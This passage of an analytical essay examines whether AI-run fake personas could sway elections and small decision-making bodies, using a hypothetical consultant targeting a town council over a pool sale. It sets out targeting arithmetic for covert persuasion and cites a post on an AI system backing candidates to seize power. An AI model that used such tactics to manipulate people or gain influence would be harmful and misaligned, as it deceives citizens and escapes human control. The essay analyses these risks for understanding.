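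Rival messages are another obstacle. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports experiments in four countries in which chatbots often moved opposition voters by ten percentage points or more, in either direction. If two parties have equally good personas, much of their influence should cancel out. This does little to help Priya, who has no personas and does not know that she is in a contest. Hackenburg and colleagues add that equal access would not guarantee a fair contest, because the companies that supply the models could decide which positions the models will argue for.

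People's existing beliefs also limit persuasion. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an American experiment in which a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes, even though nearly all of them must already have had an opinion of Trump. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence on subjects about which little other information circulates. The future of a municipal swimming pool is one such subject.

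Newer evidence that AI is persuasive has not changed the sceptics' conclusion. Simon acknowledges that evidence in Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, but still expects a limited effect on elections because political views are hard to shift and people are generally sceptical. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint, similarly predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting change in public opinion will remain difficult.

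Most of this research comes from wealthy democracies with many competing news outlets, as Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge. The sceptical case is much less secure in places like Mali and Ethiopia, which Schroeder and colleagues studied. They describe a fragmented information environment in Mali, where gatekeepers such as established news organisations are weak. In Ethiopia, online influence can be part of organised state efforts to manage public debate and mobilise supporters.

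### Decisions that need few converts

The sceptics mostly ask whether AI can persuade a mass public. The fifth step of the argument also covers persuading "the right people", who may be very few. If a council of nine is about to reject the sale of the pool by five votes to four, the consultant needs to persuade only one of the five opponents.

A narrow margin in a public vote reduces the number of people an operator has to convert, but the operator still has to find people who will listen. Suppose 20,000 residents vote on the sale and reject it by 51% to 49%. Only 201 of the 10,200 opponents would have to switch sides to reverse the result. But if the personas lastingly convert one opponent in fifty, they have to reach 10,050 opponents to convert that many.

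With only nine councillors to persuade, the operator has far more personas than targets and can't spread them out, so even a small benefit from an extra voice is worth having. Faked agreement should therefore be most useful against small groups. It also matters less that the effect of a conversation fades. If a councillor votes on the sale the evening after the conversation, the effect only has to last until then.

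However, small groups have defences that a mass public lacks. Councillors have reports from their staff, colleagues who disagree with them, and residents they meet in person. Members of an expert committee often know one another, so a stranger cannot easily join. Knowledge may also offer some protection. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, and experts might be harder to persuade.

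Concentrating personas on a few people also makes exposure more likely. If ten personas approach each of the nine councillors, and each persona independently has a 1% chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one of the ninety is exposed is about 60%. Because the personas support one another, a councillor who unmasks one has a good reason to examine the rest.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* names the heads of AI companies as obvious targets, because control of their systems would bring much more influence. It also responds to a friend of the author who objected that power is a competitive market in which other people notice a new tactic and push back. It replies that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon succeeded anyway, and that an AI system could back many candidates and wait for a crisis.

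These examples show that individuals can seize a state, but they are weak evidence that persuasion is enough to do it. All three men also had organised followers and armed force, and the author concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. One commenter on the post suggests that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for power and it might become more evenly spread. Another asks whether power would instead be concentrated among the owners of the most expensive machines. Either outcome would depend on who had access to the persuasive skill.

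### General distrust as a limit and a harm

If people stopped believing strangers online, personas would lose most of their influence. There is little sign that labels have this effect, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. General distrust of unfamiliar accounts might work better, because nobody would need to identify the fakes.

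But like a general warning, it would also weaken real people, who cannot make up for it by adding accounts, as an operator can. Suppose residents start giving every unfamiliar account half its former weight. Priya would lose half her influence. The consultant could recover his by going from five accounts to ten if influence simply adds up. Under the square-root rule he would need twenty, which he could still run, although so many might look suspicious.

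Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies in 40 countries, with more than 194,000 participants, which found that people recognise false news well but are too sceptical of true news. More suspicion could therefore lead them to reject more true information than false. Simon and Altay also warn that alarm about AI and elections could itself reduce people's trust in and satisfaction with democracy.

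People who stop trusting arguments may instead judge whether the speaker is one of their own. Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* quotes a suggestion that many people already do this by relying on hard-to-fake signs of group membership. Personas with a posting history like Anne's make those signs easier to fake.

Some operators have no reason to avoid distrust. In the *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues suggest that such operators may even welcome exposure, because the discovery of fake accounts can spread as much confusion as successful deception. This would suit a government that wants citizens to give up on public debate, but not the consultant, who needs residents to believe that their neighbours support the sale.

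Schroeder and colleagues also see possible benefits if distrust sends people to private groups and accountable news outlets. Private groups can have better norms and more context, though their members meet fewer people who disagree with them. If the town's residents moved to a group that admitted only people an existing member had met, the consultant would struggle to get five invented neighbours in. A family that wanted to keep the pool but had just moved to the town and knew nobody would also struggle to join.
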